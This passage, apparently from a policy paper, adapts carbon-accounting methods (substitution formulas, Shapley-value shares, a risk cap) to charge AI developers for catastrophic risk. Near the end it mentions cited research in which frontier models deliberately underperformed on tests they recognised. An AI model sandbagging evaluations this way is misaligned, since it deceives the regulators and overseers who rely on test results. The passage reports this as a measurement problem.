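The counterfactual charge also needs a prediction of what happens when a developer withdraws. Let *g* be its gross risk and *d* the share of its dangerous use that would move to rivals. Let *k* be the riskiness of the rivals' systems relative to its own, for the same amount of use. Then

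net charge = *g* − *d* × *k* × *g*.

This is the substitution method from life-cycle assessment, with rivals' systems in place of the displaced power plant. For a developer with a gross risk of 0.4 per cent:

| Use that moves to rivals (*d*) | Rivals' relative riskiness (*k*) | Net charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.04% |
| 0.9 | 2 | −0.32% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.08% |

The charge is positive only when *d* × *k* is less than 1. If rivals are twice as risky, it turns negative when more than half the use would move to them. A negative charge means that the developer's presence reduces total risk, so under this method the regulator would owe it a credit. Estimates of corn ethanol's land-use emissions differed by more than a factor of ten, but all the global totals were positive. Here, plausible guesses give both positive and negative charges, so it is unclear whether the developer should pay the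 regulator or the regulator should pay the developer.

Market share is a poor guide to *d* because ordinary customers of a withdrawn model might mostly choose a careful competitor, while attackers look for the weakest safeguards. But Williams and colleagues note that attackers may not know which model is easiest to misuse, and may stick with a better-known one. They may also struggle to switch, particularly from a model that a company hosts to one they must run themselves. Each of these frictions lowers *d* and raises the net charge.

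For accidents, more of the harm depends on how many people use the system. If one company weakens its protections against bad health advice because a rival has done so, its own users face a new danger, and the rival's users are no safer. The formula still applies to a company that withdraws, because some of its users would move to other systems. But the value of *d* for a complete withdrawal does not apply to a decision to weaken safeguards while staying in the market.

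When a developer withdraws a model, rivals also replace some of its benefits. Suppose the model's benefit is *b*, measured on the same scale as the risk, and rivals' models are equally useful and equally dangerous. Withdrawing the model then loses only (1 − *d*) × *b* of benefit and removes only (1 − *d*) × *g* of risk. Both shrink by the same factor, so a release that isn't worthwhile on gross figures isn't worthwhile on net ones either. A developer that says its model adds little risk because rivals offer the same thing can't also count all the model's benefits. Replacement changes whether the release is worthwhile only if rivals' systems are more dangerous or less useful than the developer's own.

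Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, on why he stopped holding back on AI and humanoid robots: "it's happening whether I do it or not". That claim sets *d* to 1 in the formula, so the net charge is zero if rivals are equally risky.

The formula also misses the case in which two systems are harmless alone but dangerous together, because it gives zero when *g* is zero. And it treats *k* as fixed, although rivals may become more or less careful once the developer has left.

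### A two-step scheme for AI

Brander and colleagues wanted companies to set targets with an attributional account and check decisions with a consequential one. A regulator could do the same for AI. It would estimate the total risk, divide it among developers by a fixed rule, and set targets that add up to no more than the cap. Before a decision such as a release or a pause, someone would estimate how it would change the total risk once rivals responded.

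Three identical developers together create a risk of 1.3 per cent, so each must reduce its share from 0.43 to 0.33 per cent to meet the cap. The table shows what one of them could do, with shares calculated as Shapley values.

| Developer's choice | Its share afterwards | Total risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.43% | 1.30% |
| Withdraw its model | 0% | 1.20% |
| Cut its own model's risk by four-fifths | 0.09% | 1.22% |
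| Give all three companies a safeguard that cuts the total by 0.3 points | 0.33% | 1.00% |

(The third row assumes that the model's contribution falls by four-fifths whichever rivals are present.)

Withdrawing its model improves the developer's account most, but attackers mostly move to the other two models, whose shares rise to 0.60 per cent each. The shared safeguard improves the developer's account least, yet it increases everyone's safety most and is the only option that brings the industry within the cap. The scheme therefore needs the consequential check, just as the food company did when farmed fish made its account look perfect.

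Sempere would use Shapley values to choose actions as well. In one of his examples, two donors can jointly fund a project worth 15 units or each fund a separate project worth 10. If each donor counts the full 15 as their own achievement, they choose the joint project and produce 15 units instead of 20. This is a good reason not to let several people claim the same result. But a developer that minimised its own Shapley share would withdraw instead of sharing the safeguard, and total risk would be 0.2 points higher.

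The opposite mistake is to judge every decision separately. If the three developers apply for licences at the same time, each can argue that its model adds only 0.1 points because the other two will go ahead. But a regulator that can refuse all three is choosing between a risk of 1.3 per cent and none. Brander and colleagues suggest that for very large changes, analysts can compare two accounts of the whole system. That would be the right check here, because the three applications together determine whether the risk exists.

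Attributed shares also help a regulator catch risk that builds up slowly. Williams and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which many small, individually reasonable increases accumulate unnoticed. Suppose the total starts at 0.9 per cent and developers make eight decisions that each add 0.05 percentage points. Each consequential estimate would be small, but the total would reach 1.3 per cent. A regulator that updated the shares after each decision would see that the cap was used up after the second.

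The scheme still has awkward incentives. A developer that pays for a shared safeguard is credited with only a third of the improvement. When a third developer enters the market, the total risk rises but the shares of the first two fall from 0.60 to 0.43 per cent, so they would pay less. Charging a higher price per point whenever the total exceeds the cap would reduce this problem, because every developer would then lose from a breach.

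A regulator may also lack authority over some developers. If one of the three is abroad, the other two have shares that add up to 0.87 per cent, but closing both would lower the total risk by only 0.3 percentage points, to 1.0 per cent. The foreign company would then use up the whole budget.

### Where the comparison with emissions fails

Although a regulator can find a country's power-sector emissions by adding up what each chimney emits, it can't find total AI risk by adding up the results of separate tests. Three results of 1.0 per cent might mean a total risk of 1.3 or 2.97 per cent, and systems that are dangerous only in combination could pass every test. The regulator therefore has to estimate the total risk directly before dividing it among developers.

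That estimate can't be checked the way emissions can. If the annual risk were 1.0 per cent, the chance of thirty years without a catastrophe would be 74 per cent, and if it were 1.3 per cent, the chance would be 68 per cent. Thirty years without a catastrophe would therefore hardly help anyone tell whether the industry had kept within the cap, and the systems would have changed many times by then.

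Analysts have to estimate the numbers from other evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of an attack without language models from historical frequencies, case studies and expert feedback, then estimates how much the models add. There is no such baseline for loss of control.

Expert surveys can fill gaps, but their estimates are hard to combine into a total. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and found that the estimated probability of catastrophic harm stayed above 5 per cent for each of 24 risks, even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective protections. The 24 figures add up to more than 120 per cent, so calculating the chance of a catastrophe would require knowing how the risks overlap. Trout's scheme would reward experts for honest and careful answers, which might improve such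 estimates but wouldn't show whether they were right.

The shares attributed to developers add up to an estimate of the total risk, which may be far from the true total. If plausible estimates range from 0.3 to 5 per cent, no rule for dividing the total among developers can show whether the industry is within a cap of 1 per cent.

Unlike metered fuel, the systems may also respond to being measured. Mehta cites research in which frontier models could deliberately underperform on tests they recognised.

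Carbon budgets also allow for correction. A country that emits too much one year can emit less the next, and regulators can tighten a cap that proves too generous, as the European Union did with its carbon market. A severe enough AI catastrophe might leave no chance to correct the mistake, and a fine afterwards could not make up for a charge that was too low. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than any AI company could pay.

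Finally, life-cycle analysts usually study buyers who are too small to affect anyone's plans. A bakery that installs an oven doesn't change the gas plant operator's strategy, and errors about single purchases can average out over millions of them. Frontier AI has a few large developers that watch each other closely, and there are too few similar withdrawals from the risk budget to estimate how the others usually respond.

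The developers can also influence the numbers that determine their charges. With a gross risk of 0.4 per cent and *d* at 0.9, a company pays for 0.04 per cent if its rivals are as risky as itself. If the rivals become 20 per cent riskier, its charge falls to −0.03 per cent, which is a credit. Under counterfactual charging, a company would therefore have a financial reason to oppose safety rules for its competitors.
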